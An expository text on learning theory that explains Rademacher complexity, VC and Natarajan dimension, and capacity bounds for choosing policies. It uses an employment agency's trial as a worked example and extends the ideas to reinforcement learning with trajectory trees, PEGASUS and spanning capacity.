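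$$\hat R_S(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\right].$$

Here $\sup$ means the highest value that any rule in the class reaches or approaches. The average inside it is the share of people for whom the rule matches the coin, minus the share for whom it doesn't. A single rule scores 0 on average, so a class with one member has complexity 0. A class that can produce every pattern always contains a perfect match, so its complexity is 1. Adding a near-duplicate of an existing rule hardly changes the complexity, because the new rule can improve the match only for the few people it treats differently. Averaging $\hat R_S(H)$ over samples of size $n$ gives the Rademacher complexity $R_n(H)$.

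For age cut-offs and 1,000 people of different ages, the Rademacher complexity is about 0.05. Ten unrelated rules would have nearly the same complexity. The largest of ten independent errors averages 1.54 standard errors, and one standard error here is $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. By this measure, the infinitely many overlapping cut-offs count as about ten unrelated rules.

The coin flips also have a direct interpretation as a proxy gap. Suppose each person's outcome $y_i$ is itself a fair coin flip, unrelated to their record. Nothing can be learned from such data. Score a rule by how well it matches the outcomes, $M_S(h) = \frac1n\sum_i y_i h(x_i)$. Every rule then has a true value of exactly 0, because no rule can predict new flips. For the winner $w$,

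$$\mathbb{E}\big[M_S(w) - G(w)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i h(x_i)\right] = R_n(H).$$

This is an equality rather than a bound because the outcomes $y_i$ have the same distribution as the coin flips $\sigma_i$. So the Rademacher complexity of a class is the winner's expected proxy gap when the outcomes are coin flips. All the rules are then equally good, so the regret is zero and a harder search can't lower true value.

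The agency can therefore estimate the complexity of its rules before it looks at anyone's earnings. It takes the participants' records, simulates coin flips, measures how closely the best-matching rule fits them, and averages the result over many repetitions. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, give a standard result that the value from one set of flips on one sample is usually within a multiple of $1/\sqrt n$ of the average. Finding the best match can be difficult, though. Bartlett and colleagues note that picking the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method works in every case.

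### From coin flips to a guarantee

Rademacher complexity also limits the proxy gap for real outcomes, which aren't coin flips. Let $g_h(z)$ be the score, from 0 to 1, that option $h$ gets on one observation $z$. Then $M_S(h)$ is the average score over the sample, and $G(h)$ is the average over the population. Define $R$ for the scores as before, with $\sigma_i g_h(z_i)$ in place of $\sigma_i h(x_i)$.

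The proof uses *symmetrization*. Imagine a second sample $S'$ of the same size from the same population, which nobody actually collects. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_h\big(M_S(h) - G(h)\big)\Big]
&\le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_h\big(M_S(h) - M_{S'}(h)\big)\Big]\\
&= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_h \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\big(g_h(z_i) - g_h(z'_i)\big)\Big]\\
&\le 2R.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because $G(h)$ is the average of $M_{S'}(h)$ over all possible second samples. Taking that average before choosing $h$ can't give a higher result than choosing the best $h$ separately for each second sample and then averaging.

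The equality holds because the two samples are interchangeable. Swapping the $i$-th observation between them changes the sign of the $i$-th difference but leaves the probabilities unchanged. We can therefore flip a coin for each $i$ to decide whether to swap.

To get the last line, we split the sum into a part for $S$ and a part for $S'$ and choose the best option for each part separately. Each part then averages $R$, because a fair coin flip with its sign reversed is still a fair coin flip.

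$G(h)$ depends on how a rule treats people whom the agency has never met, so two rules with the same pattern on the trial can have different true values. Once the imaginary second sample replaces the population, only the answers on $2n$ people matter. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used the same device and then counted patterns on those $2n$ people. For age cut-offs and 1,000 participants, the version in von Luxburg and Schölkopf guarantees with 95% probability that no score is off by more than 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the Rademacher version gives 0.09.

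That comparison requires a guarantee for a single sample, not just an average over samples. Replacing one observation changes any option's score by at most $1/n$, so it also changes the largest overestimate by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any quantity with this property. It limits the chance that the largest overestimate exceeds its own average by $t$ or more to $\exp(-2nt^2)$. Setting this chance equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the uniform convergence bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every option in the class satisfies

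$$G(h) \;\ge\; M_S(h) - 2R - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound holds for all options at once, so it holds for whichever option the search returns, even if the search is hurried or imperfect. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) checked the standard version of this argument by computer, from the definitions to the final inequality. Their proof states a technical condition that textbooks often leave out. If the class is too large to list as a sequence, the options must vary smoothly enough that a countable subset can represent the rest.

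The bound also limits expected regret, which, as in the optimizer's curse, is at most the expected gap and so at most $2R$. Widening a search can therefore lower expected true value by at most $2R$, where $R$ is the complexity of the wider class.

If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $R$ is half the complexity $R_n(H)$ of the rules themselves, as Gollakota and colleagues point out. The penalty $2R$ then equals $R_n(H)$, twice the gap that coin-flip outcomes would produce on the same scale.

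### The trial with ten groups and with a hundred

Suppose the agency sorts people into $k$ equally large groups, perhaps by age band and schooling, and gives or withholds the programme for each group as a whole. There are $2^k$ such rules. They shatter any $k$ people from $k$ different groups. Among any $k+1$ people, at least two belong to the same group and every rule treats them the same, so the VC dimension is $k$.

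The best way to match coin flips is to go with the majority in each group. In a group of $m = n/k$ people, the difference between heads and tails averages about $\sqrt{2m/\pi}$, ignoring its sign. Adding up the $k$ groups and dividing by $n$ gives

$$R_n(H) \approx \frac{k}{n}\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi k}} = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}.$$

With 1,000 people, the best apparent correlation with pure noise is therefore about 0.08 for ten groups and 0.25 for a hundred. The approximation holds only when each group has more than a few people. With one person per group, every majority is unanimous and the correlation is exactly 1.

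To convert these correlations into pounds, suppose the programme is useless and everyone earns £20,000 with or without it. The agency's scoring method then adds £40,000 to a rule's total for each participant whose coin flip agreed with the rule, and nothing for the others, so the rule's score is £20,000 × (1 + its correlation with the flips). Every rule's true value is £20,000, so the winner's score exceeds its true value by an expected £20,000 times the Rademacher complexity. This is about £1,600 for ten groups, £4,900 for a hundred, and £20,000 when each person is their own group. The last case gives the £40,000 score that the agency got when it allowed every possible rule.

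The 1,024 rules for ten groups are equivalent to about 100 unrelated rules, whose largest error would also average about 2.5 standard errors.

For a guarantee at 95% confidence, the agency divides all scores by £40,000 to put them on the 0-to-1 scale, applies the bound and converts the result back to pounds. For ten groups it should subtract £3,200 for capacity and £1,500 for the chance of an unusually misleading sample. The winner scores about £21,600 on average, so the guaranteed value would be about £16,900. The true value is £20,000, so the guarantee is correct but cautious. The guarantee also depends on a limit to what anyone can earn. If some people might earn £60,000, one participant could contribute £120,000 and the £1,500 deduction would rise to £4,600.

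Someone who knows only the VC dimension has to take a longer route. On a fixed sample, each pattern's match with the coin flips is an average of $n$ independent values of $\pm1$. It therefore satisfies the condition for the finite-class bound with $s = 1/\sqrt n$. Applying that bound to patterns instead of options gives *Massart's lemma*, the first inequality below, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma then gives the second:

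$$\hat R_S(H) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\ln \Pi_H(n)}{n}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(en/d)}{n}}.$$

The table compares the results for 1,000 people.

| Groups | Rademacher complexity | Massart's lemma, actual number of patterns | Massart's lemma, VC dimension only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.41 |

Most of the slack comes from the last step. Ten groups produce only 1,024 patterns, but the Sauer–Shelah lemma must hold for every class of dimension 10, and some of those produce around $10^{23}$. The rest comes from Massart's lemma, which does not account for overlap between patterns. In the bottom row both bounds exceed 1, the highest possible match, so they give no information.

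A method called *chaining* partly corrects for overlap. It sorts near-duplicate patterns into increasingly fine clusters and counts the clusters at each level instead of the individual patterns. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) presents it as the extension of Massart's lemma to infinite classes. For VC classes, chaining removes the logarithm, leaving a bound proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, which has the same form as the exact result for groups.

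Real records quickly split into many groups. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding by the nine inputs to a standard risk score. Although each input takes only a limited set of values, the patients fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. The researchers wanted to know in which groups a physician's judgment added information, and found that testing so many small groups created a severe multiple-testing problem. If the groups had been equally large, a rule that chose a prediction separately for each one could have reached a correlation of about 0.38 with coin-flip outcomes, getting 69% of them right. The groups were unequal, so the actual figure would be somewhat lower.

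### The largest error and the winner's error

Capacity determines the size of the largest error in a class quite closely. Bartlett and colleagues give limits on both sides for scores between 0 and 1:

$$\tfrac12 R - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2n}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_h\big|M_S(h) - G(h)\big|\Big] \;\le\; 2R.$$

The definition of $R$ used here ignores the sign of the match, which makes $R$ slightly larger. For a hundred groups and a useless programme, the formula puts the largest error between about £2,000 and £10,900, and the actual figure is £4,900. So if a class has high capacity for the available data, some option in it is sure to have a badly wrong score.

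But the search may not select the option with the largest overestimate. Bartlett and colleagues call it "crude" to bound the winner's error by the largest error in the class, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf report the common criticism that ordinary learning methods don't tend to pick the worst function available. When outcomes are coin flips, the winner does have the largest overestimate, because all the options are equally good and only luck separates them. When some options are better than others, the winner's error can be much smaller than the largest error.

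Suppose, as in the original example, that everyone earns £21,000 if offered the programme and £19,000 if not. The best rule is then to offer it to everybody, which gives average earnings of £21,000, and dividing people into groups can't improve on that. The table shows averages for a trial of 1,000 people.

| Groups | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Winner's gap | Largest overestimate in the class | Regret |
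|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £21,030 | £20,890 | £140 | £500 | £110 |
| 10 | £21,790 | £20,380 | £1,410 | £1,590 | £620 |
| 100 | £25,170 | £20,250 | £4,920 | £4,920 | £750 |
| 1,000 | £40,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 | £1,000 |

With one group, the agency chooses only between the two blanket rules, and it usually picks the right one. As the number of groups grows, more of its choices depend on luck, and the winner's gap approaches the largest overestimate while its true value falls from £20,890 to £20,000. Searching more widely does harm here, even though all of the error is sampling error, because the larger classes contain no rule better than the best one in the smallest class.

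The result is different if the programme's effect varies between groups. Suppose the programme raises earnings by £10,000 in five of ten groups and lowers them by £10,000 in the other five, with the same £20,000 average. Both blanket rules are worth £20,000. The ten-group search returns a rule worth about £24,900 on average, with a gap of only about £70. Some other rule in the class still has a score about £1,600 too high, but its true value is too low for the search to choose it.

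So Rademacher complexity alone doesn't tell the agency whether to search more widely, but it can be combined with the scores. Bartlett and colleagues describe a form of regularization that takes the winner of each class, subtracts a penalty for the class's capacity from its score, and picks the highest result. If each penalty is at least as large as the largest error in its class, then for every class, the final choice falls short of the best possible rule by no more than the shortfall of that class's best member plus twice the class's penalty. With a penalty of $2R$, which is about £1,000 for one group and £3,200 for ten, an agency using average figures would choose the single group when the effect is uniform and the ten groups when it varies. Adding the same confidence term to every penalty wouldn't change either choice.

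The bound on the winner's error can't be much tighter without assumptions about the population. Bartlett and colleagues cite a classical result that, for every method of choosing a rule from a class of VC dimension $d$, some population makes the regret at least of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. If the class contains a rule that predicts perfectly, the worst case improves to about $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors. With $d = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, these rates are 0.1 and 0.01 before constants.

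Knowing how the inputs are distributed can also let a learner find a nearly optimal rule where uniform convergence fails, as Gollakota and colleagues point out. Their examples include convex sets when the inputs have a Gaussian distribution. But they prove that this advantage disappears if the learner must also test its assumption about the inputs. For that task, low Rademacher complexity is both necessary and sufficient.

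### The same class on different data

The Rademacher complexity of a class of rules depends on how much data there is. For rules defined over a hundred groups, it is 1 with 100 people (one per group), 0.25 with 1,000 and about 0.025 with 100,000. The agency's search through the same rules would therefore be reckless with the smallest sample but fairly safe with the largest.

Rademacher complexity also depends on the kind of data. Suppose the agency has divided people into a hundred groups by age, but runs its trial at a college where all 1,000 participants belong to just two of the groups. The rules produce only four patterns on these participants, and their Rademacher complexity falls from 0.25 to about 0.04. The VC dimension is still 100, because it depends on the most difficult set of inputs that could occur. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf see this as both a strength and a weakness, because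 a bound based on VC dimension holds for every population but is often loose for the population at hand.

Which of two classes has more capacity can depend on the population. A second agency might sort people into ten groups by previous occupation. In the general population, its rules have less capacity than the rules based on a hundred age groups, 0.08 against 0.25. Among the college students, they have more, 0.08 against 0.04, if the students' past jobs are spread across all ten occupations. We can therefore compare how hard the two agencies search only for a given number and kind of people. The low figure for the age rules also applies only to people like those students. The class includes rules for every possible way of treating the other 98 age groups, and the trial provides no information about which way is best.

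## Do these measures carry over from classifiers to policies?

Capacity bounds apply to policies as well as classifiers because the proofs use only the scores that options receive. VC dimension is a good guide for a single yes-or-no decision, but it can badly understate how hard it is to find a good policy when each action affects what happens next. In that case, the right measure depends on the available actions, the number of decisions in a row, and whether the learner has a simulator.

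### One decision per person

A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, so the employment agency's targeting rules are already policies. They make one decision about each person, and that decision doesn't affect who comes next. The agency picks the rule with the highest estimated average outcome. Economists call this method *empirical welfare maximization*, and Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov set it out in 2018.

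The step from classifiers to these policies is short. Let $t_i = \pm1$ record participant $i$'s coin flip, and let $y_i$ be their earnings as a share of the most that anyone could earn. On a 0-to-1 scale, the participant adds $y_i\,(1 + t_i h(x_i))/2$ to the total for rule $h$. The rule affects this number only through its answer $h(x_i)$, whose weight is at most one half, so the Rademacher complexity $R$ of the scores is at most half that of the rules. Expected regret is at most $2R$, and chaining bounds the complexity of a class with VC dimension $d$, so

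$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \;\le\; R_n(H) \;\le\; C\sqrt{d/n}$$

for some constant $C$ that is the same for every class and population.

In *reinforcement learning*, a computer learns a policy by acting and receiving rewards. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, treat supervised learning as its simplest case, with one step, two actions and two possible rewards. In that case, the condition for learnability is the familiar finite VC dimension.

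The agency's coin flips are essential here. In *Policy Transforms and Learning Optimal Policies*, Russell (2020) studies one-off policy choices where even unlimited data may leave a policy's effect uncertain. He calls a set of policies learnable if some method of choosing from it gets close, with high probability, to the best value anyone could guarantee despite this uncertainty. His sufficient conditions for learnability include limits on capacity, but he shows that learnability can fail even in simple settings.

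If the agency can also offer a wage subsidy, it has three actions, so VC dimension no longer applies and the *Natarajan dimension* replaces it. A class of policies shatters a group of people if we can assign each person two different actions so that, however we choose between the two for each person, some policy in the class makes exactly those choices. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest group the class shatters. With only two actions, it equals the VC dimension.

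Suppose every policy offers training to the youngest people, the subsidy to those in the middle, and nothing to the oldest, with two adjustable age cut-offs. These policies shatter a set of two people aged 25 and 45. For the younger person we choose the options training and the subsidy, and for the older one the subsidy and nothing. We can produce all four combinations by adjusting the cut-offs. No choice of two options per person works for any three people, so the Natarajan dimension is 2.

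A low Natarajan dimension limits the number of patterns, much as the Sauer–Shelah lemma does for two actions. In the version that Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, uses, a class with $A$ actions and Natarajan dimension $d_N$ produces at most

$$\left(\frac{e\,n\,(A+1)^2}{2d_N}\right)^{d_N}$$

patterns on $n$ inputs. For the two age cut-offs and 1,000 people, this is about 120 million. The actual number is 501,501, and without any restriction there would be $3^{1000}$.

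### Ten decisions in a row

Now suppose the agency reviews each jobseeker every month for ten months and decides each time whether to offer a course. A person's record in June depends on what the agency offered in May, so two policies can lead to different records for the same person. Researchers model such problems as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the policy picks an action based on the *state*, here the person's current record. The state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. The number of steps is the *horizon* $H$, and a policy's true value is its expected total reward.

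In the original trial, the coin flip matched any given rule for about half the participants. With ten monthly flips, all ten match a given policy for only one participant in 1,024. A trial of 1,000 people therefore contains slightly less than one such person on average, and the agency must multiply that person's earnings by 1,024 instead of 2. If total earnings average £20,000 with a standard deviation of £10,000, the standard error of a policy's score rises from about £800 to about £22,600. This happens even if the agency compares only two policies, so capacity isn't the cause.

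This reweighting is a form of *importance sampling*. Peshkin and Shelton, in *Learning from Scarce Experience*, use it to reuse old data when a search moves to a new policy. They weight each recorded history by its probability under the new policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment contributes the same factor to both probabilities. That factor cancels, so the weights can be computed without a model of the environment.

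But the weights multiply from step to step. For $A$ actions, a horizon of $H$ steps, a policy class $\Pi$ and an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, Jia and colleagues put the number of runs needed with random actions on the order of $A^H \ln|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$. This number grows exponentially with the horizon but only logarithmically with the size of the class.

### One set of trees for every policy

A simulator can produce data for scoring every policy. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999) introduced the *trajectory tree* for this purpose in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the policy sees only part of the state.)

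1. Draw a starting record at random.
2. Simulate one possible next month if the agency offers the course, and one if it doesn't. This gives two new records.
3. Do the same from each new record, until the tree covers ten months.
4. Grow $m$ such trees independently.
5. To score a policy, follow its choices through each tree and average the total rewards over the $m$ trees.
6. Pick the policy with the highest average.

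Each policy follows a single path through each tree, with the same probability as in the simulated environment, so the score is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, stress that the same $m$ trees can evaluate every policy in the class.

Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the class has a million policies. About 3,500 trees are enough to estimate all million values to within 0.05 with 95% probability. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean. A ten-month tree has 2,046 simulated transitions, so 3,500 trees require about 7 million. Simulating 3,500 separate runs for every policy would require 35 billion transitions.

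The trees turn policy search into the kind of learning problem that capacity bounds already cover. Each tree is one observation, and each policy gets a score on it. Two policies that agree at every decision point in the trees get the same score, so we can count patterns as before. With two actions, $m$ trees have $m(2^H-1)$ decision points. If the class has VC dimension $d$, the Sauer–Shelah lemma and Massart's lemma give

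$$\mathbb{E}[\text{proxy gap}] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2d}{m}\,\ln\frac{e\,m\,2^H}{d}}.$$

The tree grows exponentially with the horizon, but the bound depends on the logarithm of its size, which grows linearly. For $d = 10$ and 10,000 trees, the bound is 0.13 for one step, 0.17 for ten and 0.21 for twenty. A longer horizon hardly worsens overfitting to a given number of trees, but each tree requires much more computation. A twenty-step tree needs about 2.1 million simulated transitions.

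Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues found that a more familiar method, *certainty equivalence*, implicitly uses the same idea. The learner samples every action in every state several times, fits a model to the results, and adopts the policy that is optimal in the model. Picking one recorded sample for each combination of state, action and time step gives a "world" with no randomness, which we can use to score any policy, just as we can use a tree. A policy's value in the fitted model is its average score over all such worlds. The worlds aren't independent because they share samples, but a version of Hoeffding's inequality still applies.

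The capacity of the class is a factor in their bound on the samples needed. With $S$ states there are $A^{SH}$ possible policies, and the factor is the logarithm of that number, $SH\ln A$. Planning without restrictions in a fitted model therefore means searching a very large class, which is one reason to consider restricting the policies when the model may be wrong.

### Fixing the random numbers in advance

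*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) describes a method from 2000 that needs less computation than trees. Most simulators are programs that call a random number generator. Ng and Jordan have the learner supply the random numbers instead, which makes the simulator a fixed function $g(s,a,p)$. It takes a state, an action and a random number $p$ between 0 and 1, and returns the next state. For example, if a course gives someone a one-in-three chance of finding work, $g$ can return "in work" when $p$ is at most 1/3 and "still looking" otherwise.

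A *scenario* is a starting state and a list of random numbers, one for each step. The learner draws $m$ scenarios, runs every candidate policy on the same scenarios, and picks the policy with the highest average reward. A scenario specifies a whole tree, because $g$ gives the next state on any branch that a policy might take. The learner stores only one random number per step, so different branches share random numbers, but this doesn't affect the proof.

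Ng and Jordan consider processes without a fixed end, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its face value, with $\gamma$ below 1. Rewards more than a few multiples of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away then hardly matter. Their Theorem 1 concerns two actions and a policy class of VC dimension $d$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy's score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value if the number of scenarios is at least some polynomial in

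$$d,\quad \frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon},\quad \log\frac1\delta,\quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Neither the number of states nor the complexity of the environment appears. The winner's regret is then at most $2\varepsilon$, by the same argument as for any uniformly accurate proxy. Essentially the same result holds for any finite number of actions, if the class has low capacity in a suitable sense.

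Ng and Jordan tested the method on a small maze with eight possible observations and four actions. They ran all $4^8 = 65{,}536$ policies on the same scenarios and found that a few scenarios were enough to pick a good policy. They then scrambled the simulator's random numbers by multiplying each one by a whole number between 1 and 1,000 that depended on the state and action, and keeping only the fractional part. This left the transition probabilities unchanged, but the search returned slightly worse policies, so the result depended partly on how the simulator used its random numbers.

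### A simple class with an unlimited need for data

With infinitely many actions, the simulator's design can matter much more. Ng and Jordan consider arguably the simplest class of policies that uses all the actions, in which each policy picks the same action in every state. They prove that for some simulator of a very simple environment, no number of scenarios makes all the scores accurate.

In their example, every run starts in the same state. Whatever the action, the next state is equally likely to give a reward of $+1$ or $-1$, and then the run ends. Every policy therefore has a true value of 0.

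The simulator decides the outcome in a complicated way. We can list all the sets that consist of finitely many intervals between 0 and 1, with rational endpoints and a total length of one half, as $U_1, U_2, U_3, \dots$. The simulator assigns $U_i$ to action $a_i$, and the reward for that action is $-1$ if the random number $p$ falls in $U_i$ and $+1$ otherwise. Both outcomes have probability one half, as they should.

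If we draw any number of scenarios, say a million, their random numbers are a million points, and we can cover half the line with intervals that avoid all of them. Some set in the list does this, so the action that goes with it scores $+1$ in every scenario. Its average score is 1, but its true value is 0. Drawing more scenarios would only change which action gets the perfect score.

This proxy gap causes no regret because all the policies are equally good. Adding an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 creates regret. The new action is the best choice, but it scores only 0.5, so it loses to an action with a lucky set. The regret is then 0.5 for any number of scenarios.

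A simpler simulator that gives $-1$ whenever $p$ is at most one half, whatever the action, solves the problem. All the original policies then get the same score in every scenario and have identical errors, so none can come out ahead by luck. The policies and the environment are the same with both simulators, so a measure computed only from the policies can't distinguish the two cases, but the Rademacher complexity of the *scores* can. With the complicated simulator it is 1 for any number of scenarios, because the sets can match any pattern of coin flips, and with the simple simulator it is 0.

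For infinitely many actions, Ng and Jordan therefore measure the capacity of the policies and the simulator together. Each policy $\pi$ defines a function $f_\pi(s,p) = g(s,\pi(s),p)$ that maps the current state $s$ and random number $p$ to the next state. They represent a state as several coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and put three conditions on these functions and the rewards.

- For each coordinate, the functions have a limited *pseudo-dimension*. This extends VC dimension to functions with numerical values. A class shatters a set of inputs if we can choose a threshold for each input so that the functions produce every pattern of "at or above" and "below".
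- The functions are smooth, in the sense that a small change in the state or random number changes the next state by at most $B$ times as much.
- The reward is a smooth function of the state in the same sense.

A polynomial number of scenarios is then enough again. The number needed depends on the pseudo-dimension, the number of coordinates and random numbers, the logarithm of $B$, and the accuracy, confidence and discounting terms in Theorem 1. The logarithm matters because small differences can grow by a factor of $B$ at every step. Ng and Jordan note that their smoothness conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, it can also be enough for the policies to have few parameters and for the policies, simulator and rewards all to need only a limited number of arithmetic operations.

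They also tested continuous actions on a simulated bicycle that had to reach a goal one kilometre away. Each policy had 15 weights for the force on the handlebars and 15 for the rider's lean, and the search used only 30 scenarios. They trained ten policies and tested each on 50 rides. The worst distance was about 1.07 km, while earlier work on the same simulator had reported distances of about 7 km and a best ride of 1.7 km. Each policy had as many weights as there were scenarios, so counting parameters would have been a poor guide to overfitting here too.

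### How far can the policies spread?

Ng and Jordan's theorems bound the number of scenarios needed, not the number of runs a search makes on them. If nothing in the environment is random, one scenario gives every policy's exact value, so the proxy gap is zero. But the learner still has to run a policy to learn its score, and if only one of a million policies earns a reward, finding it may take close to a million runs. A search that stops early will probably return a policy with high regret, even though the proxy gap is zero.

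Jia and colleagues introduced *spanning capacity* to measure this difficulty. Take any environment without randomness, and count the different combinations of state and action that policies in the class can reach at a given step. The spanning capacity is the largest such count over all steps and all environments of this kind:

$$\mathfrak{C}(\Pi) = \max_{h\le H}\;\max_{M}\;\big|\{(s,a) : \text{some } \pi\in\Pi \text{ reaches } s \text{ at step } h \text{ of } M \text{ and takes } a\}\big|.$$

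A high spanning capacity means someone could hide a reward in any one of many places. Each run visits only one place per step, so the learner needs roughly as many runs as there are places.

Their example of a class with low spanning capacity is the class of *singleton* policies. Each of the $H$ steps has its own $K$ possible states. A singleton policy takes action 1 in one particular state and action 0 everywhere else. There are $KH$ such policies, and $K$ can be as large as we like.

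In an environment without randomness, a policy that always takes action 0 follows one fixed path. A singleton policy follows the same path unless the path passes through its special state. There it takes action 1 and may leave the path, but it takes action 0 from then on. The policies have had $h$ chances to deviate by step $h$, so they can reach at most $h+1$ combinations of state and action at that step. The spanning capacity is therefore $H+1$. For 20 steps this is 21, however many policies the class contains, while unrestricted policies could reach about a million combinations.

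Singleton policies have a VC dimension of 1, because each takes action 1 in at most one state. *Threshold* policies also have a VC dimension of 1, but their spanning capacity can be very large. Suppose each state has a number, and each policy takes action 1 when that number is at least the policy's cut-off. Li shows that with $K$ cut-offs, where $K$ is a power of two, the spanning capacity is the smaller of $K$ and $2^H$.

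An environment can work like a binary search. If 1,024 policies have cut-offs from 1 to 1,024, the first state can show 512, so that policies with cut-offs up to 512 take action 1 and go one way, and the rest go the other way. The next state shows 256 to the first group and 768 to the second, which splits each group in half again. After ten decisions, every policy has reached a different state. This is why a class with the same VC dimension as age cut-offs can require exponentially more experience over many steps, even though age cut-offs were about as easy to learn as a class can be with one decision per person.

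Jia and colleagues prove that spanning capacity determines how much data a learner needs from a simulator that it can start in any state. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in the class with probability $1-\delta$, in whatever environment it faces, the learner needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\mathfrak{C}(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta \quad\text{samples, and}\quad \frac{H\,\mathfrak{C}(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}\quad\text{are enough.}$$

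The two expressions differ by about a factor of $H\log|\Pi|$. The upper bound comes from a version of trajectory trees in which the learner simulates only the branches that some policy in the class would take. For singleton policies and 20 steps, this requires at most 420 simulated transitions, compared with 2.1 million for the full tree.

For infinite classes, $\log|\Pi|$ is infinite, so Li replaces it with the Natarajan dimension. His upper bound contains the product of this dimension and the spanning capacity, while his lower bound contains their sum, with the Natarajan dimension divided by $H$. He doesn't know whether the lower bound can be raised to a product. Both quantities matter either way, because the Natarajan dimension limits how well policies can fit chance outcomes in a set of trees, and the spanning capacity limits how large each tree must be. With a single step, the spanning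 capacity is at most the number of actions, so the agency could ignore it in its original trial.

Spanning capacity is a worst-case measure, like VC dimension. It is the highest value, over all environments, of *coverability*, which measures how well a single well-chosen set of data could cover everything the policies reach in a given environment. Coverability depends on the environment, much as Rademacher complexity depends on the data distribution.

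But Li proves that a learner can't always benefit from low coverability, even with a full simulator. In his example, the learner is either on track or off track at each step, so the coverability is only 2. There are $2^H$ policies, each a fixed sequence of actions, and only one sequence stays on track to the end and earns a reward. The learner can't see whether it is on track. It sees only a random code from a set so large that codes almost never repeat, and it needs exponentially many samples to find the right sequence. A learner can benefit from low coverability if it also has a list of candidate formulas for the value of each action in each state, and one of them is right.

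### Learning without a simulator

Often the learner has only *online* access, meaning it picks a policy, runs it from the beginning, and sees what happens. It can't choose which state to start from. The agency is in this position with real jobseekers, because it can't return someone to March and try a different offer.

The learner's choice of what to try then affects what it learns. Peshkin and Shelton illustrate this with two problems, each with one action whose average reward is 1 and another whose average reward is 0. In "hidden treasure", the better action usually gives a reward of -10 but gives 1,090 one time in a hundred. In "hidden failure", the worse action usually gives a reward of 10 but gives -990 one time in a hundred. They found that concentrating on whichever policy looked best so far did much worse than random sampling in the first problem and slightly better in the second.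 The policies and their true values were the same in both problems, so the capacity of the class can't explain the difference.

Jia and colleagues show that spanning capacity isn't enough to guarantee efficient online learning. For long horizons $H$, they construct a policy class with spanning capacity at most $2^{O(\sqrt H\log H)}$ for which an online learner needs at least $2^{\Omega(H)}$ runs to find a policy within $\varepsilon = 2^{-\sqrt H}$ of the best. The number of runs therefore grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

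Their environment resembles a huge collection of $2^{2H}$ combination locks. In a small share of them, the right policy raises the chance of a final reward from one half to three quarters. Each run starts at a random lock, so the learner will almost never get the same one twice. It can't go back and change a single step in a sequence of actions it has tried, and the states don't show whether it has already made a mistake. A simulator would let the learner return to the same lock any number of times. The difficulty also disappears if the transitions aren't random, and Jia and colleagues' simulator bounds then hold for online learning too.

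Efficient online learning is possible if the class also has what Jia and colleagues call the *sunflower* property. The property requires a small *core* of policies and, for each policy in the class, a small set of special states. For any stretch of a run under a policy in the class, either some core policy could have produced the same stretch, or the stretch must enter one of the special states after its first step. The learner can then run the core policies, reuse the data to score all the others, and deal with the special states separately.

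For singleton policies, the core can consist of the policy that always takes action 0 and, for each step, a policy that takes action 1 at that step and 0 at all others. A run under a singleton policy contains action 1 at most once, so some core policy could have produced it, and no special states are needed. The same core works for policies that take action 1 in up to three chosen states, with those states as the special ones.

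Jia and colleagues' algorithm, POPLER, first finds out which special states a policy is likely to reach. It can ignore the others at the cost of a small bias. If the core has $K$ policies and each policy has at most $D$ special states, the number of runs it needs is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H D^6\,\mathfrak{C}(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^4}\right)K^2\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}.$$

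The sunflower property isn't enough by itself either, so the guarantee needs both conditions. Jia and colleagues left open whether a single property of the class determines exactly when online learning is efficient. In 2025, Li's thesis still listed how much data online learning requires as an open problem.

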